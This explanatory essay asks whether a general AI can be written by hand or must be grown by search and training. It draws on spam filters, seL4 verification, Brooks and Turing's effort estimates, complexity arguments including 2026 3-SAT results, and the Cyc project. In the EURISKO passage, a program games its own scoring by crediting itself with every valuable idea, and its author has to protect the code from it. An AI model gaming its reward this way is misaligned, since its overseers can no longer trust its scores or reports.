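# Can people write a general artificial intelligence, or must it be grown by search and training?

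## What it means to write or to grow an intelligent program

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Engineers disagree about how anyone could build one. Some expect to design it, the way a team designs an operating system. Others think it has to come from an automatic process that tries many candidates and keeps the better ones. In *Technology Design or Evolution?* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson asked whether engineers should design or evolve a system as complex as an AI beyond human intelligence.

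In Jurvetson's account, both design and evolution have drawbacks. Designed systems are predictable and efficient, and engineers understand the parts well enough to reuse them elsewhere. But these systems break easily, and in his judgement they had solved only simple problems by 2006. Evolution has the better record on complexity, since it produced living things. Its drawback is what he called "subsystem inscrutability", meaning that engineers may know how the process ran and still not know how its product works inside. His example was a program evolved by the computer scientist Danny Hillis, which sorted numbers well but whose code was a mystery. A longer version on Jurvetson's blog, *the dichotomy of design and evolution* (2006), extends the point to trained neural networks. Anyone who wants to reuse part of such a system elsewhere has to reverse-engineer the system first.

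A program is written if an author put in each rule and could say what it is for, and grown if an automatic process found the working parts by keeping whatever scored well. The two main ways to grow a program are evolutionary search and training. Evolutionary search makes random variants of a design, keeps the best scorers and repeats. Training starts from a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, and changes the weights step by step to reduce the network's error on examples or increase its reward.

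### One small task, written and grown

Programmers have tried all of these methods on the job of telling spam from ordinary mail. SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, contains hand-written rules such as this one, which Conrad (2007), in *Detecting Spam with Genetic Regular Expressions*, quotes:

`Subject =~ /(Your Lucky Day|(Attention:|ONLINE) WINNER)/i`

The rule matches any subject line containing "Your Lucky Day", "Attention: WINNER" or "ONLINE WINNER", in capitals or not. A person typed all of it and could explain every word.

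Rules like this work well at first. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, found that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives (good mail flagged as spam by mistake). He spent about six months writing rules, but the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more good mail. So he stopped writing rules and had a program count how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. The counts revealed signs of spam he had never thought of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which indicated spam as reliably as any pornographic term.

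Conrad went further and evolved the rules themselves. He ran the mail gateways of a company with 12,000 employees, and some scam letters kept slipping through, such as one from a supposed fund manager who offered a share of diverted investor funds. He supplied 1,155 lines of text from scam mail and 14,799 lines from ordinary mail. He also wrote a procedure that turned lines of scam text into search patterns, by randomly keeping some words and loosening others to "any capitalised word" or "anything at all". Any pattern that matched even one line of ordinary mail dropped out. The rest received a score:

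$$\text{score} = n \times \left(1 + \frac{200 - L}{200}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of scam lines the pattern matched and $L$ is its length in characters, so short patterns that matched many lines scored best. In each generation the top third survived. The program combined each survivor with a second parent, chosen at random with better odds for higher scorers, and made random deletions in some of the offspring. After ten generations and 208 seconds, the best score had risen from 5.64 to 50.58.

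No person wrote the winning pattern. It is a list of ten alternatives, most of which make sense to a reader: "LOTTERY", "WINNING", the surnames of two supposed widows, "YOUR" followed by two words in capitals. One alternative is the fragment "ive" at the start of a line, probably the tail of a word that a mail program had split in two. No sensible author would write that, but it survived because it raised the score. It had matched one line in the first generation. The winning pattern is 111 characters long and scores 50.58, which means that it matched 35 scam lines. Without the fragment, it would be five characters shorter but would match only 34 lines (if no other alternative catches the same one), and its score would fall to 49.98.

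The pattern also contains "Lottery", which Conrad himself pointed out is a problem. Honest people use the word in mail too, but his sample of ordinary mail happened not to include it, so the scoring did not penalize it.

People wrote SpamAssassin's rules for detecting spam, but an automatic process set the number of points each rule is worth. The program treats a message as spam when its total passes a threshold. According to SpamAssassin's wiki, the points were set by an evolutionary search up to version 3.0.0 and by a small neural network afterwards. *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool* (Stern, 2004) reports that the search took several hours on a fast machine, while training the network took about 15 seconds of processor time.

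Stern's network has a single unit. It adds up the weights of the rules that a message triggers, together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$f = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if rule $i$ fired and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is that rule's weight. The right answer $t$ is 1 for spam and 0 for ordinary mail. The program computes an error signal, $E = y(1-y)(t-y)$, and changes the weight of every rule that fired by $E$ times a step size, divided by one more than the number of rules that fired. Suppose $b$ and all the weights start at zero and a spam message triggers three rules. Then $y$ is 0.5 and $E$ is 0.125. With Stern's default step size of 2, the three weights each rise by 0.0625, and the same message would now score slightly above 0.5. If the message had been ordinary mail, the three weights would have fallen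 by the same amount. The program repeats this process for the whole collection, 15 times by default.

People supplied the rules, the formulas and the examples. The examples were about a million messages that some 15 volunteers had sorted by hand, according to SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*. The process then set how many points each rule carries, and some of the results look like mistakes. For example, a rule called BAYES_80, for mail that word statistics rate as probably spam, can carry more points than BAYES_99, for mail that they rate as almost certainly spam. According to SpamAssassin's documentation, near-certain spam usually sets off other rules too, so it needs fewer points from BAYES_99, and the lower figure helps keep legitimate mail from being marked as spam. Somebody had to work out this explanation afterward, and it depends on which rules tend to fire together across the whole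 collection of mail.

Each weight in Stern's network at least belongs to a named rule. The networks behind chatbots have up to billions of weights, most of them in layers between input and output where nobody wrote rules for them. According to Gyges in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, people write the mathematics, the training code and the objective, and the training procedure fills in all the details. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the engineers to gardeners, who choose the soil and the seeds but don't directly control the growth. How much researchers can later read from the weights is disputed.

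### Could people write an AGI, could they afford to, and could they check it?

Arguments about design and evolution tend to treat these questions as one. In the discussion under his blog post, Jurvetson quoted a line from a book by Hillis, "We will not engineer an artificial intelligence", and then a second passage in which Hillis says that people cannot expect to understand an intelligence by taking it apart as if it were a designed machine. The first claim is about what people can build and the second is about what they can check, so either could be true without the other.

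Every program is a finite string of symbols, so in a trivial sense a person could type any program, including one with a billion weights. Typing the weights wouldn't count as writing the program, because the typist couldn't say what any of them was for. To write a general intelligence, people would have to learn enough rules, and the reasons for them, to cover everything it does. Some engineers argue that a general intelligence is too large for that.

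Most of the evidence from spam filtering concerns how much work it takes to write the rules, rather than whether people can write them. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes hand-written rules as slow to maintain, easy to get wrong and in constant need of updating as spammers change their habits. But the same review reports that Symantec Brightmail, a filter built on rules, did well from 2004 until the end of the decade and kept pace with a statistical rival. Writing the rules took a lot of work, but a company with enough staff could do it. In his essay *Software 2.0* (2017), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued more generally that, for a large share of real problems, it is much easier to collect examples of the behaviour people want than to write the program. He predicted that AGI would certainly take the form of trained networks. His reasons concern effort and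 performance, so they don't settle whether people could write an AGI.

Someone could accept all of Karpathy's argument and still worry about how to check a grown program. One of Jurvetson's readers asked how the US aviation regulator would regard an evolved machine as the pilot of a passenger aircraft. Jurvetson answered that passengers already rely on an evolved system, the human pilot, and that the regulator deals with the risk by requiring a co-pilot. He is right that people trust things they can't take apart, but their trust in pilots rests on long experience of how humans fail, and a newly grown system has no such record. A second copy of the same system would also be a poor co-pilot, since it would tend to make the same mistakes.

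### What checking involves

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must do. Testing means running the system on chosen cases and comparing the results with what people wanted. It gives evidence only about cases like the ones tried. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that the system meets its specification in every case the proof covers. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. The paper *seL4* reports a proof connecting an abstract specification to a program of 8,700 lines of C. In the talk *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick describes the result as covering all possible behaviours, but warns that "verified" doesn't mean free of bugs.

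That warning is about the trusted base, the parts that a proof takes for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions in this case, including that the hardware works, that some hand-written low-level code is correct, that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have worked correctly, and that the proof checker is sound. The specification is also part of the trusted base, because a program can match it perfectly and still do the wrong thing if the specification itself is wrong.

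Nobody has an exact specification of spam, so nobody can prove that a filter sorts mail correctly, whether a person wrote the filter or a search found it. But people can prove narrower statements. For example, if a few lines of ordinary code deliver all mail from the user's contacts before the filter sees it, a programmer who knows nothing about how the filter works can still prove that it never hides a message from a contact.

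Grown systems might be harder to verify for two separate reasons. The first is that people mostly grow systems for tasks they can't specify, though a hand-written program for the same task would face the same obstacle. The second is specific to grown systems, whose parts have no stated purpose, so a checker has nothing to compare each part with. Conrad's pattern shows that this second difficulty depends heavily on size. A search found the pattern, but anyone who reads the notation can go through its ten alternatives in a minute and strike out "Lottery". Nobody can do that with billions of weights, and Gyges argues that this makes it much harder to verify that a model will do what people want.

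The word "verify" also has a looser use in this debate. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes Karpathy's contrast between written software, which automates what people can specify, and trained software, which automates what they can verify. Karpathy meant testing on an enormous scale, not proof. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, he asks for a task that a machine can restart, attempt many times and score automatically. Such testing is enough to grow a capable system, but it has the same gap as Conrad's experiment, where the scores did not cover a word missing from the sample.

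### Part written, part grown

People wrote SpamAssassin's rules and the program that adds up the points, but the points themselves were grown. Another of Jurvetson's readers proposed a similar mix as a general plan, in which engineers would evolve parts such as a vision system and a language parser separately, give each a well-defined interface, and connect them with conventional code. They could then see what passes between the parts, even if they couldn't see inside them. *Software 2.0* describes a reason to merge the parts instead. When two trained networks work together, engineers can train them further as one, which Karpathy counts among the advantages of using trained networks. The combined system may well perform better, but it no longer has an interface where people have fixed what the signals mean.

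Today's most general AI systems are trained neural networks surrounded by ordinary code, called a harness, that runs the network in a loop, gives it tools such as a file editor, and limits what it may do. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven such systems, about four million lines in all. The smallest harness, with about 100 lines, had reported results on a standard test of fixing real software faults in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size. The figures come from different models and dates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the ability to do the task comes from the network's trained weights. The larger harnesses add safety controls, recovery from failures and control of costs.

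A grown system can also write ordinary code. A coding agent is a language model in a harness that lets it write, run, test and revise code with little human help. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loads a dataset, writes a statistical analysis, runs it, reads the output and corrects its own code. AI developers now routinely use such tools to write training code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so grown systems already help produce their successors.

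Whether an agent's code counts as written depends on how the agent arrived at it. If each rule is there to meet a stated requirement, and a reader can check that reason against the code, the program has what people value in written systems, no matter who or what typed it. If the agent instead tries five hundred variants and keeps the one with the best score, the program is grown, even if it is in tidy Python with a comment on every line.

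## The argument that a general intelligence is too large for people to write

Engineers who expect to grow an AGI often argue that it needs a very large program. One person can keep only a small part of such a program in mind, and a bigger team has to spend more of its time keeping its members in agreement. They conclude that no team can design the whole of a program beyond some size, and that an AGI would exceed that size. People have put numbers on most of these steps, and the numbers make the task look less difficult than the conclusion suggests.

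### How much there is to write

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated the size of a program that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ran from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ binary digits (bits). Turing favoured the low end and thought most of the storage held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the program needed more than $10^9$ bits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He produced about 1,000 bits of program a day, so he reckoned that about sixty people could write it in fifty years if they discarded nothing.

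The multiplication works only if nobody takes a day off:

$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$$

With 250 working days a year, the sixty people would need about 67 years. Turing's own figure comes to only 3,000 person-years, and IBM spent more than that on a single product within two decades. Brooks, who managed the development of the operating system OS/360, reports in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that IBM put about 5,000 person-years into it between 1963 and 1966. If Turing was right about the size, a large company could have paid people to write the program.

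Turing wanted a faster method, though he did not say that the task was impossible. He proposed to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain has little mechanism and a lot of blank paper, so that people could program the mechanism fairly easily, and he expected the teaching to take about as much work as teaching a human child. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it should go faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. He also saw a drawback, which was that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, whereas people who use a machine for ordinary computation try to have a clear picture of its state at every moment.

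The human genome gives another idea of how much someone would have to write before the teaching starts. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so each carries 2 bits:

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 750 \text{ megabytes}$$

The genome needs a living cell to read it, but the design that a brain inherits through its DNA can't hold more information than the genome does. This limit doesn't apply to what the brain learns afterwards. The highest estimate of the brain's storage that Turing mentioned is more than 160,000 times the size of the genome. So the genome limits the size of a child machine, but writing down everything an adult knows might be a far larger job.

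In his essay for MIT Technology Review, Jurvetson claimed, without giving sizes, that Microsoft Word is larger than the human genome. The genome amounts to 750 megabytes, so Word would have had to be larger than that in 2006. A compact disc holds about 700 megabytes, so any version of Word that fitted uncompressed on one disc was smaller than the genome. The claim is more plausible if one counts only the 1 or 2 percent of the genome that codes for proteins, which is 7.5 to 15 megabytes. But that leaves out the stretches that control when genes switch on, and a brain can't develop without those.

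Jurvetson made the comparison to show how little designers achieve with a lot of code, but it also weakens the argument from size. If 750 megabytes are enough to specify a newborn's brain, the part of an AGI that people have to write may be no larger than programs that companies already sell. But evolution never selected for a genome that people could read. The fact that engineers can write a program of that size when they are free to organize it for their own convenience doesn't show that they could work out one that nobody organized for them.

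### What one person can learn and what a team adds

In 2024, supporters of writing AI as ordinary code estimated that a person who learns one concept a minute for 20 years will know 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, this would cover 100 million lines, which was their figure for Apple's macOS. But there are about 10.5 million minutes in 20 years, so their learner never sleeps. Someone who studied for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get to

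$$60 \times 8 \times 250 \times 20 = 2.4 \text{ million concepts}$$

or 24 million lines. Even this person never forgets anything and never needs more than a minute to learn something. So one reader could know at most about a quarter of a program the size of macOS after a 20-year career spent only on reading it.

Four or five such readers could cover the whole program between them, but they would also have to learn how their parts fit together. Brooks explained why this gets expensive. If each of $n$ people has to coordinate with every other, the number of pairs is

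$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A team of three has 3 pairs of people, Turing's sixty programmers would have 1,770, and the 1,000 people who worked on OS/360 at its peak had 499,500. Someone who already knows the project must also spend time training each newcomer.

Brooks gave an example in which three people have four months for a job of 12 person-months. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them while the other two keep working, which leaves seven person-months of work for five people in the last month. Dividing the work again also wastes some of what the team has done, and testing takes longer. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined. His general rule, known as Brooks's Law, is "Adding manpower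 to a late software project makes it later."

He wanted as few people as possible to design a system, because otherwise its parts would not follow one idea. One arrangement he recommended was a team of ten in which a single chief programmer designs and writes the program and the others support him. But small teams are slow. Brooks supposed that ten excellent people would be seven times as productive as mediocre ones, and that they would gain another factor of seven from having fewer colleagues to talk to. They would still have needed about ten years to build OS/360:

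$$\frac{5{,}000}{10 \times 7 \times 7} \approx 10$$

He feared the product might be obsolete by then. A small team could take longer than a working life to write a program many times larger than OS/360.

All of this makes large programs expensive, but Brooks's own project, OS/360, shows that people can finish them. It was late, used more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate, but by 1975 he called it "quite reliable". His formula for pairs applies only where every part of the work has to be coordinated with every other part. Brooks himself noted that the number of people a project can use depends on how many independent subtasks it has.

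### Building in layers

People can build a modern operating system that nobody understands as a whole because they divide it into layers, and each programmer needs to understand only one. Someone writing a text editor can save a document by calling a function with a file name and some text, without knowing how the disk works. Whoever writes the disk software doesn't need to know how documents are structured. Both rely on a compiler, a program that translates their code into machine instructions that neither will read. Each programmer needs to know the interface to the others' code, which is a fixed description of what that code accepts and what it gives back.

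Interfaces greatly reduce the coordination that Brooks worried about. Suppose 1,000 people work in 100 teams of ten, where everyone coordinates with their own team and each team coordinates as a unit with every other team. This requires coordination between 4,500 pairs of people and 4,950 pairs of teams. The total of 9,450 pairs is less than 2 percent of the 499,500 in an undivided group. If the teams mostly read each other's published interfaces instead of holding meetings, the number falls further.

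Brooks estimated that a component that has to fit precisely defined interfaces takes at least three times as much work as the same program standing alone. Making it general, well tested and well documented triples the work again, to at least nine times the original. The work of testing components together is harder to limit, because the number of combinations grows very fast. But interfaces also let testers check components separately. A tester can compare the disk software with its description without knowing anything about the editor. The seL4 team even proved an operating-system core correct against its specification, though this took a great deal of labour.

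So size alone doesn't prevent people from designing a system. The parts of an operating system pass only a few kinds of signal between them, and each signal has a fixed meaning. General knowledge may not divide up this way. Whether a message that begins "You have won" is good news depends on whether the reader entered a competition, who sent it, whether real competitions ask winners for a fee, and perhaps whether a friend is joking. A programmer writing the part of an AGI that deals with prizes couldn't list in advance every fact it might need from the other parts. SpamAssassin's odd-looking points for near-certain spam are a small example of this dependence, because they depend on its other rules. People have tried to write such knowledge down on a large scale, most persistently in the forty-year Cyc project.

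Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, raised a similar difficulty for AI research as a whole. He listed nearly sixty candidate building blocks for general intelligence, such as memory, attention and planning, and asked who would put them together. Sixty parts form about as many pairs as Turing's sixty programmers do. A version of one part may work well with some of the others and badly with the rest, so engineers can't perfect each part on its own before connecting them. The efforts he knew of had combined between six and thirteen parts. Many of his building blocks are trained networks, so what he called the manual path already relies partly on training. A team that wrote every part by hand would know what each was for, but it would still have to find out which versions work together.

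Still, most facts rarely bear on each other. Dentists don't consult geologists, and people run hospitals and governments in which each person has only a fraction of the knowledge the organisation uses. A program could keep its facts in a shared store and fetch the ones it needs. Programmers would then have to write rules for deciding which facts are relevant to a new situation, and those rules might themselves require knowledge of almost everything. Whether people could write an AGI in layers depends largely on whether they can keep such rules manageable, which can't be judged from the size of the program.

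### Programs that may have no short explanation

Jurvetson made a stronger claim, which would rule out layers altogether. He appealed to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational equivalence, which suggests that there may be no shortcut to understanding what evolution produces, so people would have to run every step of the process and look at the result. If an intelligence is like this, it may have no parts whose purposes an engineer could describe, and so none to define an interface for.

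Some programs have no short explanation, in one exact sense. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ strings that are more than ten bits shorter, so no method of description can shorten more than one string in a thousand by more than ten bits. But the strings that do something useful as programs are a tiny and unusual minority, and counting doesn't show whether the intelligent ones among them have a structure that people can follow.

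A long computation doesn't always need a long explanation, either. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 64 discs the solution takes $2^{64}-1$ moves, about 18 billion billion, which is too many to carry out by hand. But the rule for it fits in a few lines: move the top 63 discs out of the way, move the largest, and move the 63 back on top. Anyone can prove that the rule works without making any moves. So even if people can't predict each step of a program except by running it, they may be able to prove the property they care about. Wolfram's idea doesn't rule that out. It would be a problem for someone who wanted to know in advance everything that an evolved mind will do, but engineers don't know that about their own operating systems either.

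### The record of hand-designed AI

The most influential argument for growing AI comes from the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) described a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually someone does much better with a simpler method that uses far more computation. Sutton attributed this to the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years, and a method that can use it all will overtake one that relies on human effort. He concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should write only the methods by which a system discovers things for itself.

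Clune described the same trend, most clearly in computer vision. In the early decades, researchers tried to program vision entirely by hand, and it worked poorly. Then they wrote detectors for edges and textures and let a learning program decide how to use them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power to train the whole system, which performed better and was useful for more tasks. By 2019, automatic search was starting to replace people even in choosing the layout of the networks, and a layout found by search held the record on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Clune expected the trend to continue until an algorithm could learn everything that general intelligence requires, and he proposed a research programme to build such an algorithm.

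Sutton's chess example fits the argument less well than the others. People wrote the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Sutton says that learning played little part in it. It won by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The match showed that a simple written program on fast hardware can beat written programs with more chess knowledge, which is no reason to think that an AGI has to be grown. The modern networks in his vision example aren't purely grown either, because they still have convolution built in, a rule people chose that applies the same small pattern detector all over an image.

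A more general reply is that a trend away from hand design doesn't prove that people can't write a general intelligence. Researchers stopped designing vision systems by hand when they had something better, so the record doesn't show how far they could have got. The record also favours tasks that suit search and training, because a machine can score a game automatically and people can label millions of pictures. Clune thought the first AGI was more likely to come from an automatic process, but he had "high uncertainty" and said that the manual path could still win.

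Clune also pointed out that growing a general intelligence is the only method known to work, since evolution has already done it, though he conceded that it took an unfathomable amount of computation. Evolution's success is no evidence that writing one will fail. A grown AGI might even make a written one easier, because Clune expected that researchers could compare many grown systems and see which features an intelligence needs. The record is a good reason to bet that the first AGI will be grown, but a much weaker reason to think that people could never write one.

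### Is an AGI too hard to find?

In a forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a writer called Squark tried to state the difficulty mathematically. If some formula could score every program for intelligence, designing an AGI would mean finding a program with a high score. Squark conjectured that the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the program. There are $2^L$ strings of $L$ bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. A program of 100 bits is only about as long as a dozen letters of text, but trying all the programs of that length would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second.

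The conjecture is about the difficulty of finding the program, which could still run fast once found. Squark supported it mainly with analogies to NP-complete problems. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Squark argued that an AGI would similarly be one solution to many problems, because people could hand it any problem they liked, and that mathematics seems to rule out tools that are too good to be true.

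If the conjecture were true, it would be as much an obstacle to growing an AGI as to writing one, since evolutionary search and training also have to find the program. Squark accepted this and concluded that people would have to copy the human brain.

The argument has to explain how evolution, which also had limited time and resources, produced people. Squark gave an anthropic answer, which relies on the fact that only intelligent beings can ask the question. In an infinite universe, even an extremely unlikely accident happens somewhere, and everyone who wonders about it lives in a place where it happened. To account for the late and rapid appearance of human intelligence, Squark also supposed that the brain has an easy part, which natural selection could improve step by step, and a hard part, which appeared in one of our ancestors by luck.

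This saves the conjecture but makes it very difficult to test, because no success of evolution on Earth could count against it. One commenter under the post objected that dolphins, octopuses and some birds are quite intelligent without being close relatives of ours, so intelligence is unlikely to depend on one lucky accident. Another noted that computers already beat people at chess but struggled to recognize objects in a jungle, as a wolf can. If the lucky step came between chimpanzees and humans, the abilities we share with chimpanzees should have been easier to reproduce. Squark admitted that the argument involved some "handwaving" and that its treatment of luck and observers was badly oversimplified.

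The strongest objection is that engineers don't need the best program, or even the shortest good one. Commenters pointed out that simple rules of thumb often find good answers to NP-complete problems, although nobody knows a fast way to find perfect answers in every case. A search can also do far better than blind guessing if it gets feedback on partial progress. Training gets this feedback from every error, as it did with Stern's spam network. Developers found the weights of the networks behind chatbots this way, when trying every combination would have been infeasible. These networks already do a wide range of intellectual work, and developers could not have found them if finding such a program took time exponential in its length.

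One commenter also argued the opposite, that a program for the best possible general intelligence needs only a few hundred lines of code. This program would consider every possible program up to some length and use the one that does best. It would be general, but far too slow to use. So an AGI needs a large program only if it also has to answer within a reasonable time.

### What the 3-SAT result changes

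In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic overturned a standard assumption about how hard such searches are, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether any assignment of values to $n$ true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. The obvious method tries all $2^n$ assignments. The hypothesis held that every method takes exponential time, meaning that for some constant $\varepsilon$ above zero, 3-SAT cannot be solved in time $2^{\varepsilon n}$.

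Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the $O$, the fraction is about 1.05 for a thousand variables, so there is no saving. With $2^{10{,}000}$ variables it is still about 0.13. An older and weaker hypothesis from 1990 survives. Brunner and colleagues prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon$ above zero, so a running time of $2^{n^{0.99}}$, for example, would refute it.

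Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that, even after his improvements, Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones on general 3-SAT only above about $2^{8.6 \text{ billion}}$ variables. He also proved that, under his running-time estimates, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything below about $2^{6000}$ variables. The observable universe contains roughly $2^{266}$ atoms. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist who had long doubted the hypothesis, told AFP that the refutation is "still a theoretical result", though he thinks it opens the way to much more efficient computing (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

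The result matters only a little for Squark's conjecture. It removes one reason for confidence, because experts had based hundreds of studies on the belief that 3-SAT needs fully exponential time, and that belief was wrong. But Squark offered only analogies between designing an AGI and NP-complete problems, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically give a faster way to find an AGI.

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the saving to every computation that guesses an answer and then checks it. Searching for a program fits this description if someone can write an exact test for the program to pass. However, the saving depends on the total number of steps, including those of the test. Suppose the program is a billion bits long and testing it takes $10^{15}$ steps. Trying every program would take about $2^{10^9}$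 tests. In Strassle's bound, again without the hidden constant, the exponent is about $0.8 \times 10^{15}$, so the new method would be far slower than trying every program.

A fast method for all NP problems would change much more, because it would quickly find a program that passes any test that is quick to run. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. If no such method exists, some NP problems have no fast solution, but designing an AGI might not be one of them, so Squark's conjecture could still be false.

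## Cyc: forty years of writing common sense by hand

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down what everybody knows. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia", and led it until his death in 2023. He wanted to write enough common sense for a machine to learn the rest by reading, and later by doing experiments, rather than write a whole AGI. Turing's child machine was a similar idea, but Turing hoped it could start almost blank. Cyc therefore tests whether people can write a machine's starting knowledge, and whether the machine then begins to learn.

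### AM and EURISKO

Lenat had first tried to make machines discover things for themselves. His 1976 doctoral project, AM (Automated Mathematician), started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, according to Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025). One heuristic was that if a concept has very few examples, a more general version may be worth exploring. AM scored each possible task, always did the highest-scoring one, and kept any promising new concepts. It arrived at the natural numbers and the primes, though Lenat had to recognize and name them. It then got stuck on elementary arithmetic. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed this to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it opened up.

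Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could invent heuristics too. In 1981 a fleet it designed won a tournament of the war game Traveller. Johnson writes that EURISKO had "some help from its inventor", and Lenat put his own share of the credit at 60 percent. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships, while EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured. But the program also found ways to cheat. One of its heuristics earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable idea, and Lenat had to put some of the code where EURISKO couldn't change it. In the mornings he deleted bad heuristics and added better ones, but the program eventually stopped making discoveries.

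Both programs were partly grown, since they kept whatever scored well. Sutton's history of AI favours methods that discover things for themselves, but Lenat concluded from his own experience that discovery depends on how much a program already knows. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) gave the example of a doctor who thinks of a disease as an enemy army and gets the idea of containing it. They also expected a program with broad knowledge to learn faster, because it could record a new fact as a variation on an old one. The expert systems of the time held rules for a single specialty and lacked this broad knowledge. Lenat liked to tell a story about one that diagnosed a rusty car with measles because it had reddish spots.

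Stanford Magazine reports that a consortium of American technology companies, formed out of fear of Japanese competition, funded Lenat's long project. Copeland, in *CYC*, puts the initial budget at $50 million. The plan was to write a million rules by hand and have the machine start learning from text in the mid-1990s. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, recalled that he and Mary Shepherd began "knowing we had little chance of success", because they saw no alternative.

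### How a sentence becomes a rule

The team started with encyclopedia articles, but soon saw that Cyc needed the facts these articles leave out, such as that you have to be awake to eat. To find them, Cyc's ontologists, the people who wrote its knowledge, looked through random pieces of text for places where the writer had relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) uses the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its" means the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. If "head" were "roof", "its" would mean the barn's. So a Cyc ontologist writes down that horses have heads, and then asks how far the fact generalizes. "Animals have heads" is still true, with a few exceptions. The same sentence leads to other facts that nobody bothers to state, such as that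 a horse has only one head and keeps it for life.

A software tool can help an ontologist generalize a rule, for example from "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". The ontologist has to stop there, because different objects can share a price or an owner. The ontologist then writes the rule in CycL, Cyc's logical language, and assigns it to a context. Another tool flags any existing rule that seems to contradict the new one. Often both rules are right, but in different contexts. For instance, there are Jedi in *Star Wars* but not in the real world.

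A general rule can save an enormous amount of writing. To work out that a cartoon moose and a cartoon mouse are different individuals, it helps to know that no moose is a mouse. For 10,000 kinds of living things, the number of such pairs is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} \approx 50 \text{ million}$$

Listing every pair of biological groups that have no members in common would take more statements than Cyc has ever held. The ontologists instead gave Cyc the standard biological classification and a rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

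Lenat changed the language itself early on. At first each concept was a form with slots to fill in. That suits "Austin is in Texas", but not "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and it's worse for statements about what one country believes another one wants. CycL became a higher-order logic, which can make statements about other statements. It also forces the writer to be exact where English isn't. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but Swedes share one king and don't share one mother. With $y$ standing for any Swede, the logical forms are

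$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\text{king}(x,y) \qquad\qquad \forall y\,\exists x\;\text{mother}(x,y)$$

The left one reads "there is some $x$ who is king of every $y$", and the right one reads "for every $y$ there is some $x$ who is the mother of $y$".

### Is the parent smiling?

Lenat and Marcus show how such rules answer a question. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The description doesn't say. In logic, it states that there is a person $p$ with a daughter $d$, that $p$ sees an event in which $d$ walks, and that $d$ never walked before. The answer depends on six rules of common sense:

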